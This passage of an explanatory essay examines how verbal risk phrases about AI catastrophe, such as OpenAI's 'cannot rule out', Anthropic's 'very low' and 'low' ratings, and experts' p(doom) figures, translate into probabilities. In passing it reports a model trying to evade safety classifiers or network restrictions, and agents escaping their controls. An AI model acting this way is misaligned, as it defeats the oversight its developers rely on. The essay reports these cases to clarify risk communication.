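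That range applies only if companies do automate AI research by 2030. Eva shows how to handle such a condition when ranking claims by likelihood. Someone who updates their beliefs by the standard rule of probability will consider A at least as likely as B after learning E if and only if they already considered "E and A" at least as likely as "E and B". Nadia can therefore think that automation followed by catastrophe is more likely than automation without catastrophe, while finding both improbable. If she gives automation by 2030 a 10 percent chance, the chance of both automation and catastrophe is between 3.3 and 8 percent. Her overall probability of catastrophe could be higher, because a catastrophe might also happen without automation.

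A reader's impression of the phrase is poor evidence for the fourth step, since people tend to read a phrase as meaning a higher probability when the event is severe. Official scales help only if the speaker follows one. Asking the speaker is better, and for very improbable events the comparisons can use long runs of coin tosses. The probability of ten heads in a row is about one in a thousand, and of twenty about one in a million.

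### The extinction statement of 2023

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement whose signatories included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and named pandemics and nuclear war as other society-wide risks.

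Extinction is certainly a catastrophe, but the sentence gives no deadline, conditions or probability word. "The risk of extinction" implies only that there is some chance of it. The rest of the sentence is about what the world should do, and the worse a danger is, the less probable it has to be to deserve priority. Suppose someone gives priority to any danger with an expected toll of at least a million deaths, such as a 1 percent chance of a pandemic that kills 100 million. With a world population of eight billion, extinction would qualify at a probability of one in 8,000. Someone else might require a probability of at least 5 percent. Both could sign the statement, and so could someone who thinks extinction is more likely than not.

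The warning therefore converts to a probability above zero, with no upper limit. Many people signed the same sentence, so we also have no reason to expect that they all meant the same probability. Nadia could tell us which alternatives she had in mind, but each signatory might give a different answer.

The signatories' sentence compares the priority that the dangers deserve, so its mention of nuclear war does not give a probability of extinction from AI. The outcomes also differ in kind, because a nuclear war need not cause extinction. The headline of the Center's own press release put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", and Engadget's headline, *AI presents 'risk of extinction' on par with nuclear war*, went slightly further. A reader who took "on par" to mean "equally probable" could apply an estimate of the chance of nuclear war to extinction from AI, but the signatories did not agree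 that the two were equally probable.

The press release cites a poll in which 61 percent of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. That figure is the share of people who held this belief, each of whom could have had almost any probability in mind.

### What OpenAI could not rule out

A more recent warning is about a capability. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, the company wrote of Astra, a model it had not yet released, that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". "Critical" is a level in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

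- It can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, and develop working ways to exploit them, without human help.
- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish when someone gives it only a broad goal.

The warning is therefore about a step towards a possible catastrophe. Astra could have the capability without ever attacking anything. The warning also doesn't need a deadline, because Astra has either already met the threshold or it hasn't, just as the die under its cup has already landed.

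"Cannot rule out" is a possibility phrase that, read strictly, conveys almost no information. Eva discusses a principle called *regularity*, on which anything that could be true is more likely than a contradiction, however strong the evidence against it. If ruling something out meant judging it no more likely than a contradiction, nobody who accepted regularity could rule out a critical capability in any model. Eva also mentions the view that certainty is only ever practical certainty for the purposes of some inquiry, which fits OpenAI's usage better. The company had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the "High" level rather than "Critical", so it had been willing to treat the question as settled for them. For Astra, the probability of a critical capability must have been higher than OpenAI was prepared to disregard. The phrase doesn't indicate whether that probability was 1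 percent or 20 percent.

A listener might infer an upper limit on the probability because OpenAI did not say "likely", but the phrase it used here also had an official function. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the assessment led the company to expand its safety testing and pause internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A company that has to act as soon as it can't exclude a capability has less reason to say how probable the capability is. The range for 7 August therefore runs from a small unknown number to nearly 100 percent.

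OpenAI's wording became stronger over the next few weeks. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said "we now believe Astra meets" it. Even if "believe" is as weak as "think" is on Goodman's account, OpenAI must have put the probability above one half, because Astra either meets the threshold or does not. The firm designation of Astra as a "Critical" model suggests a much higher figure.

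Astra turned out to meet the threshold, which was six times as probable if "cannot rule out" meant a 60 percent chance as it was if the phrase meant 10 percent. One case can't show how OpenAI generally uses the phrase, but this one is some evidence against reading it as a polite way to call something improbable.

None of these numbers would be the probability of a catastrophe. OpenAI announced that Astra met the threshold, but wrote in the same document that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. To estimate the probability of a catastrophe, we would also need the probability that, despite the safeguards, someone misuses Astra or it acts without authorisation, and the probability that the resulting attack is catastrophic. If the probability of the capability were 90 percent, and each of the other two were 1 percent given the steps before it, the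 probability of a catastrophe by this route would be about one in 11,000.

Press reports kept fairly close to OpenAI's words. Axios repeated "cannot rule out", while Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*, used "may", as OpenAI did a week later. The difference could still affect a reader's estimate, because "may hit" sounds like an event still to come. In Kucharski's survey, the median answer for "might happen" was 40 percent, but OpenAI had given no such figure.

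### Anthropic's "very low" and "low"

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses labels to rate the risk that its models will cause serious harm through *misalignment*, meaning that they act against their developers' intentions. It publishes the ratings in system cards, which describe how it tested a model before release. Anthropic rated the risk "very low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, and "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September.

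| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Very low | Low |
| Outcome | "significantly harmful outcomes" | "catastrophic harm" |
| Role of misalignment | Misaligned actions "substantially" enable the outcome | Misalignment causes the harm |
| Period covered | Not stated | Not stated |
| Numerical range for the label | None | None |

Taken literally, the two ratings cover different events. Every catastrophic harm is presumably a significantly harmful outcome, but a significantly harmful outcome need not be catastrophic, so the risk in the September row can't be greater than the risk of the broader outcome at the same date. On this reading, the risk would have risen by more than the step from "very low" to "low" suggests, because the higher label went to the narrower event. It seems more probable that Anthropic was describing the same risk loosely, because it presents the change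 as a revision of a single assessment.

It can also be unclear whether a label rates the catastrophe itself or an event that makes one more likely. The July card describes the danger as misaligned actions that "irreversibly and substantially raise the odds of a later global catastrophe". Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a model takes such an action, and that the action would raise the chance of a later catastrophe from 1 to 2 percent. The model then adds 0.01 percentage points, or one in 10,000, to the probability of catastrophe. A reader converting "low" into a number has to decide whether it describes the 1 percent or the 0.01 percent.

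The number also depends on the time period, which the warning leaves out. A constant risk of 0.1 percent per half-year would add up to about 1 percent over five years.

A "low" chance is one below some limit that depends on the context. A 5 percent chance of rain is low, but hardly anyone would call a 5 percent chance of dying on a flight low. Anthropic presumably has a strict limit in mind when it writes about catastrophes, but it doesn't give one with either rating. Its decision to release the models suggests that it finds the risk tolerable, but we can't infer an upper limit from that without knowing what level it would refuse to tolerate. The safest conversion of "low" is therefore "below one half, and probably far below", which is too vague to be much help in deciding how much to spend on prevention.

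Anthropic's comparisons are more informative than its labels. It rated the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible", and later rated the risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The July card repeats this judgement and dates the increase to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 again rates the risk as "very low" but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. So the risk rose at least once without leaving the category. We can put these ratings in order, but we can't tell from them whether the risk rose by a tenth or a hundredfold.

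Anthropic says it raised the rating to "low" because disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain, although it believed its arguments "likely still supported a lower risk designation". Its best estimate may therefore not have risen, and the label may reflect the upper end of a range. If Anthropic had first thought the risk was between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000, and later could exclude only risks above one in 1,000, the label could reasonably change even if the middle of the range barely moved. Converting "low" into a single percentage would lose this information about how sure the company is.

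In the July card, Anthropic also says it believes that its safeguards make the catastrophic risk from help with known chemical and biological weapons "low but still not negligible". If the company uses the same scale for both risks, it ranked this one above misalignment. But it doesn't say that it does, so the comparison is uncertain.

According to the July card, Claude Opus 5 tried to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, or to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01 percent of the responses that Anthropic monitored. This figure measures how often Anthropic observed behaviour that it does not regard as a significant risk, and a reader could mistake it for the probability of a catastrophe. That probability could be much lower, because these actions were harmless by comparison, or higher, because the model produces so many responses and one bad action might be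 enough.

Mistakes in a verbal label are also hard to notice when the label has no numerical definition. On 25 June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, where the summary had rated alignment risk as "low" and the detailed section had correctly rated it as "very low". Anyone who read only the summary would have seen the higher rating and had nothing there to check it against.

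When Anthropic raised the rating in August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the change as a rise in the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations. This is close to Anthropic's own name for the danger, but a hurried reader could take it to mean the chance that a model misbehaves at all, and Anthropic had already observed misbehavior. SiliconANGLE changed the meaning more. It reported that Anthropic had estimated a "very low" *chance* of such situations, and it grouped them under smaller hazards, apart from catastrophic harms such as biological weapons. Anthropic's system cards describe them as the situations that could lead to a global catastrophe.

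## Do people disagree when one uses words and the other percentages?

A phrase can conflict with a percentage even when nobody can convert the phrase into a number. For example, "There is no chance of a catastrophe" contradicts "The chance is 1 percent". Most phrases are less definite, so whether they conflict with a percentage depends on what the words mean and exactly what the two speakers are talking about.

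### Which statements conflict?

Suppose Maya and Tom both describe how likely the same AI catastrophe is by the same deadline, Maya in words and Tom in percentages. Their statements conflict if they can't both be true.

| Maya's description of a catastrophe | Tom's figure | Do the statements conflict? |
|---|---:|---|
| "unlikely" | 10% | No |
| "not inevitable" | 90% | No |
| "likely" | 20% | Yes, if "likely" requires more than one half; not necessarily, if she is comparing many separate outcomes |
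| "likelier than a pandemic as deadly" | 5% | Only if the pandemic's probability is 5% or more |
| "impossible" | 1% | Yes |

"Unlikely" and "10 percent" are compatible on every account of what "unlikely" means. If the word sets an upper limit on probability, the limit only has to be above 10 percent. If it expresses a ranking, "no catastrophe" has to rank above "catastrophe", and it does when their probabilities are 90 and 10 percent. But Maya and Tom may still hold different views, because she might have 0.1 percent in mind, or 40 percent. We would have to ask her to find out.

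If "likely" means a probability above one-half, it conflicts with "20 percent." The two are compatible if Maya means that a catastrophe is more likely than each of the alternatives she is considering. For example, she might have six scenarios in mind and give catastrophe 20 percent and each of the others 16 percent. Asking her whether she thinks a catastrophe is more likely than not would show which meaning she intends.

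Maya's comparison with a pandemic is harder to judge. Tom gives an AI catastrophe 5 percent, so he should accept her statement if he gives the pandemic 2 percent and reject it if he gives the pandemic 8 percent. In either case, he still wouldn't know her probability for an AI catastrophe. She might give the pandemic 10 percent and the AI catastrophe 15 percent. If Tom's numbers are 2 and 5 percent, they agree that the AI catastrophe is more likely but disagree about the probability of each event.

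### Disagreeing about what counts as small

Two people can also agree on the number but disagree about which word describes it. If Maya and Tom both put the probability at 10 percent, she may call that a small chance while he calls it a large one. More evidence about AI won't settle their disagreement, because they already agree about how probable the catastrophe is. Similarly, two basketball coaches can both measure a player at 190 centimetres and disagree about whether he is tall.

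The philosopher David Chalmers suggests testing such disputes by banning the disputed word and seeing whether any disagreement remains. Without "small", Maya and Tom don't disagree about the probability, but they may well disagree about what to do. They are probably arguing about whether a 10 percent chance justifies slowing AI development, just as the coaches are probably arguing about whether to pick the player. The philosophers David Plunkett and Tim Sundell use the term *metalinguistic negotiation* for an argument over which standard to apply. They stress that it can be a serious disagreement, because people act on the words they settle on.

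Recent remarks by Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could differ only in wording. 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), a Chinese report of Hinton's interview with the Guardian, says he told the paper that nobody would get into a car with a 10 percent chance of overturning. In a CNN interview in September 2026, covered in The Tribune's *Chance that things go wrong*, Amodei says there is "some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". Someone who believed that the chance was exactly 10 percent could agree with both men. But Amodei didn't commit himself to that figure, and mentioned it only as an example of a way of talking that he now finds unhelpful.

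### Do the public positions on AI catastrophe conflict?

In September 2026, many people learned for the first time that AI researchers give probabilities for human extinction, after Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, published a resignation post. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) is about extinction, but the odds it reports, 10 percent, 20 percent and "sometimes far higher", are for an AI catastrophe. We need to check which outcome such figures refer to before comparing them with anything.

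| Speaker | Wording | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, to the Guardian | 10–20% | Human extinction | The coming decades |
| Hinton, to NDTV | 10–20% | Catastrophic harm | None given |
| Hinton, to the BBC | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills all humans | Potentially within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic researcher | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | The next decade |
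| Amodei, to CNN | "not all that high" | "things go wrong" | None given |
| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | Not worried "at all" | AI wipes out humanity | None given |
| Gary Marcus, critic of the AI industry | "not going to" happen | AI kills all humans | 2030 |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive | 0% | AI destroys the world | 2030 |

Hinton's and Huang's estimates are compatible, although their dispute looks like the clearest conflict because both give percentages. NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call* sets Hinton's 10–20 percent against Huang's 0 percent, but Hinton's figure is for catastrophic harm at any time and Huang's is for the destruction of the world by 2030. Someone who expects no serious danger until the 2040s, for example, could accept both. Hinton's answer to the BBC covered a shorter period, but even a 10 percent risk over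 ten years could fall entirely after 2030.

Huang and Hinton do disagree about whether such figures are useful. In Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026), Huang says of Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific." Hinton largely concedes this and has called the figure a gut feeling. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything but trying to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. By that account, "10 to 20 percent" conveys much the same thing as "a serious possibility".

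Hubinger and Marcus also use different deadlines. Hubinger's post, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, covers ten years. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, denies that AI will kill all humans by 2030. If the risk were the same every year, 10 percent over ten years would be about 4 percent by the end of 2030. If the risk grows as AI improves, the figure for 2030 would be lower. Hubinger and Marcus could therefore both be right.

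"Is not going to" doesn't contradict Coxon's "could" either. People say "I could win the lottery, but I'm not going to" without contradicting themselves. But Marcus also tells readers that they don't need to worry about the scenario, and argues that nobody has explained convincingly how a hostile and superintelligent machine would kill every last person. That objection would still apply after 2030, so he probably does disagree with Hubinger, although the headline alone doesn't establish it.

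Whether two people disagree can depend on which event they mean, as an earlier essay by Marcus shows. In *Why my p(doom) has risen, dramatically*, Marcus recalls that before he raised his estimate, he thought a catastrophe was likely but outright doom was "vanishingly unlikely". (*P(doom)* is the nickname for a person's probability that AI will destroy humanity or do comparable harm.) If "likely" means more likely than not, he considered a catastrophe more probable than Hinton does, even though Hinton is the one known for warning about AI. Perhaps Marcus counted smaller disasters as catastrophes. On extinction, their views did conflict, because no ordinary use of "vanishingly unlikely" covers 10 percent.

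LeCun expresses an attitude rather than a probability. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline applies "zero concerns" to extinction, but in the article the phrase is about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, which he considers preventable. It would be strange to feel no worry about a 10 percent chance that everyone dies, so LeCun presumably thinks the chance is far lower. This inference relies on an assumption about what he cares about, as well as on what his words mean. It also sets no exact limit, since he might be equally calm at one in a thousand and one in a billion.

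Amodei has described the risk in both words and percentages. In September 2025 he told Axios that there was a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". A year later he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". His estimate may have fallen, or he may regard 25 percent as not all that high. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) also says that doom is not inevitable, which is consistent with any probability of doom below 100 percent.

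### When a mismatch does not matter

Probability estimates can sometimes be compared even when they are about different events. If one event can't happen without another, the first can't be more probable than the second. If AI causes extinction within the coming decades, it will also have caused "extinction or similarly severe disempowerment" within a century, so anyone who gives the first event a probability of 10 percent must give the second at least 10 percent.

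In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers about almost the same broader event, and their median answer was 5 percent. Hinton therefore disagrees with the median respondent, and the difference in wording makes the gap larger. His figure is closer to the mean answer of 14.4 percent, which was pulled up by a minority of respondents with much higher estimates.

A 2022 forecasting tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about two events. For human extinction caused by AI by 2100, the median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12 and about 2 percent. Comparing the experts' 12 percent with the superforecasters' 0.38 percent would greatly exaggerate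 their disagreement, because those figures are for different events. For the same event, the experts' median was about six to eight times the superforecasters'.

The probability someone gives may also take other people's opinions into account. In 2024 Hinton said that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he gave a lower figure publicly because many colleagues he respects are less worried. If one person says 50 percent and another says 10, they may disagree about AI, or one of them may have allowed more for the possibility of being wrong.

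### Dice and forking paths

Amodei objected that the 10 percent figure sounds like a roll of the dice, as though nobody could influence the result. In the fuller account of his answer in NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, he prefers to say that the future could take different paths, and that the chance of disaster is very low on the right ones but could be higher than 10 percent on the wrong ones.

We can write this with probabilities. If *r* is the chance that the world takes a right path, then

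P(disaster) = *r* × P(disaster | right path) + (1 − *r*) × P(disaster | wrong path).

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of disaster is 1 percent on a right path and 30 percent on a wrong one.

| Chance of taking a right path | Overall chance of disaster |
|---:|---:|
| 90% | 3.9% |
| 70% | 9.7% |
| 30% | 21.3% |

The people in all three rows have identical views about AI and differ only about whether companies and governments will behave sensibly. If one of them said "4 percent" and another "21 percent", an audience would assume that they disagreed about the technology. Likewise, someone who calls disaster "very unlikely" and a colleague who calls it "quite likely" may differ only about whether the industry will take precautions.

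Amodei is right that one overall figure leaves out a lot, but this is a reason to give more numbers rather than none. "Very low" on the right paths might mean 3 percent or 0.01 percent, and people deciding how hard to work for those paths would want to know which.

### The case against numbers

A stronger objection is that nobody has grounds for any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) call the practice "pseudo-quantification" and say it makes speculation look rigorous. They consider three ways to support a probability. An insurer can count past car accidents, but no set of past cases resembles the arrival of superhuman AI closely enough. An astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics, but no comparable theory predicts what advanced AI will do. That leaves the judgement of experts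 and forecasters, and we can't check how well they estimate the probability of an event that has never happened.

Forecasters' records on other questions don't help much, because mistakes about rare events barely affect the usual score. This *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 percent and a forecaster says 1 percent. This tenfold error adds an average of only (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to her score. Saying 60 percent when the true chance is 50 adds 0.01, more than a hundred times as much, so a forecaster could exaggerate every small risk tenfold and still have an excellent record.

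In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal explains that more data of the kind we already have would not fill the gap. Extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but that estimate would describe current systems, and the worry is about future ones.

In 2023, AI Impacts asked another group of researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by a human inability to control advanced AI. Their median answer was 10 percent, compared with 5 percent for extinction or disempowerment from AI in general, even though the narrower event can't be more probable. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but many respondents seem to have had no settled number before they read the question.

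Hinton would probably accept most of this. According to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he called 10 percent not unreasonable, then immediately said that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

### The case for numbers

Words have the same problem as numbers. "Unlikely" is also a claim about how probable the catastrophe is, so if nothing we know supports "10 percent", it is hard to see what supports "unlikely". "Unlikely" sounds more modest because it covers a wider range, but a speaker can be just as modest with figures by saying "somewhere between 0.1 and 10 percent". The ends of that range may be as poorly supported as a single figure, but the listener can see and challenge them.

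People who use words can also disagree without noticing it, as the members of Sherman Kent's board did over "serious possibility" until he asked them for numbers. Committees that write warnings about AI could easily miss their own disagreements in the same way.

Percentages also make it easier to check how accurate a forecaster was. If Maya calls ten events "unlikely" and two of them happen, she can say that she never claimed they were impossible. If Tom gives each of the ten a 1 percent chance, the same result is strong evidence that his estimates were too low. Nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction, but people can check forecasts of the steps that might lead there, such as an AI system breaking into a well-defended network by a given date.

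The best evidence that fine distinctions in probability are informative comes from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 numerical forecasts and rounded them to coarser categories, including seven that correspond to the phrases American intelligence analysts use. They reported in 2018 that rounding made the forecasts less accurate, and that the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. So when a skilled forecaster says 65 percent rather than "likely", the extra precision is usually informative.

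This evidence doesn't apply to forecasts of extinction, because the tournament's questions had answers within months or a few years and the forecasters learned from their results. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept all of it and still deny that anyone can tell a 1 percent chance of extinction from a 5 percent one, and they seem to be right about that. But that doesn't mean policymakers can treat the risk as negligible. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Their critics add that if the probabilities are too unreliable to justify restrictions on AI, they are also too unreliable to show that restrictions would make catastrophe more likely.

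In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) takes a position between the two camps. He accepts that experts' guesses may be the best evidence available, but recommends that analysts also use methods of handling uncertainty that don't require a probability.

### A definite comparison without a definite number

The ranking view explains how a speaker can refuse to give a number without being evasive. Maya might be sure that an AI catastrophe is more likely than an equally deadly pandemic, yet have no opinion about whether the probability of the catastrophe is closer to 3 percent or 30 percent. In a set of probability measures that represents her view, every measure gives the AI catastrophe a higher probability than the pandemic. One measure might assign them 3 percent and 1 percent, and another 30 percent and 20 percent.

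Maya neither shares nor contradicts Tom's estimate of 5 percent, since it lies within the range she leaves open. If an interviewer presses her for a figure and she says "10 percent, I suppose", a newspaper can report that she thinks the risk is twice as high as Tom does, but the interviewer would have created that disagreement. However, if Tom gives the pandemic 8 percent and the AI catastrophe 5 percent, he contradicts Maya outright, although she has never mentioned a number.

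Hinton's answers to the BBC fit this pattern quite well. He said it would be "very foolish" to assume the risk was as low as 1 percent, and that 10 percent was not unreasonable. These answers rule out very low figures but leave a wide range above them. If that is his considered view, he disagrees with anyone who puts the risk at 0.1 percent, but may not disagree with someone who says 5 or 25 percent.

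But comparisons also need evidence. Someone who can't tell whether the probability of extinction from AI is 0.1 percent or 10 percent may not be able to say whether it is more likely than extinction from a pandemic. The only advantage of the ranking view is that people don't have to go beyond the comparisons they can support.

### When words are enough to act on

A precaution gives the number a use. Suppose a precaution costs C and would certainly prevent a loss of L. Without it, the expected loss is *p* × L, where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe. On expected value, the precaution is worth taking if *p* × L is greater than C, or in other words if

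*p* > C/L.

If the precaution costs $1 billion and the loss would be $100 billion, C/L is 1 percent. At a probability of 10 percent the expected loss is $10 billion, so the precaution is a bargain. At 0.1 percent the expected loss is $100 million and the precaution costs ten times too much. "Unlikely" describes both cases, so it doesn't help anyone decide. Some other phrases do:

| Description of the catastrophe | Range left for its probability | Take the precaution? |
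|---|---|---|
| "cannot rule out" | Above 0 | Unsettled |
| "unlikely" | Below 50% | Unsettled |
| "more likely than not" | Above 50% | Yes |
| "likelier than" a known 2% risk | Above 2% | Yes |
| "less likely than" a known 2% risk | Below 2% | Unsettled |
| "less likely than" a known 0.5% risk | Below 0.5% | No |

A phrase is precise enough for the decision when every probability it could mean lies on the same side of C/L. Maya therefore only has to say whether she thinks the catastrophe is more likely than drawing the one marked raffle ticket from a hundred, which takes one question instead of the long series needed to find her exact probability. If she and Tom both say yes, they can agree to pay for the precaution, even if he has 5 percent in mind and she has no number.

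Few precautions are certain to work. If this one would prevent only a quarter of the risk, it reduces the expected loss by *p* × L/4, so *p* has to be above 4 percent to justify it. It is then not enough to know that the catastrophe is more likely than a 2 percent risk. A precaution can also create a danger of its own. Amodei told CNN that going too slowly would put the wrong people in charge of the technology, which would make the probability of things going wrong very high. Anyone who accepts this has to subtract the added risk from the risk that the slowdown removes, which can't be done with verbal labels such as "low" and "very high".

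The rule is least helpful for extinction itself. If a precaution would cause 8,000 deaths and extinction would cause eight billion, C/L is one in a million, and we can't determine from any survey or forecasting record whether the probability of extinction is above or below that threshold. Counting future generations makes L much larger and the threshold even lower. Neither words nor percentages can then settle the decision, and people have to argue about whether expected value is the right guide when probabilities are so small and uncertain.

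For larger probabilities, the rule explains why people who agree on a number can still argue about whether it is small. Getting out of Hinton's car is a minor inconvenience for a passenger compared with a serious accident. If C/L is 1 percent, a 10 percent chance of overturning is ten times the chance needed to justify walking. Slowing AI development could have much bigger drawbacks, for instance if it delayed new medicines. Someone who put C/L for a slowdown at 20 percent could accept Hinton's 10 percent, agree with him about the car, and still oppose the slowdown.
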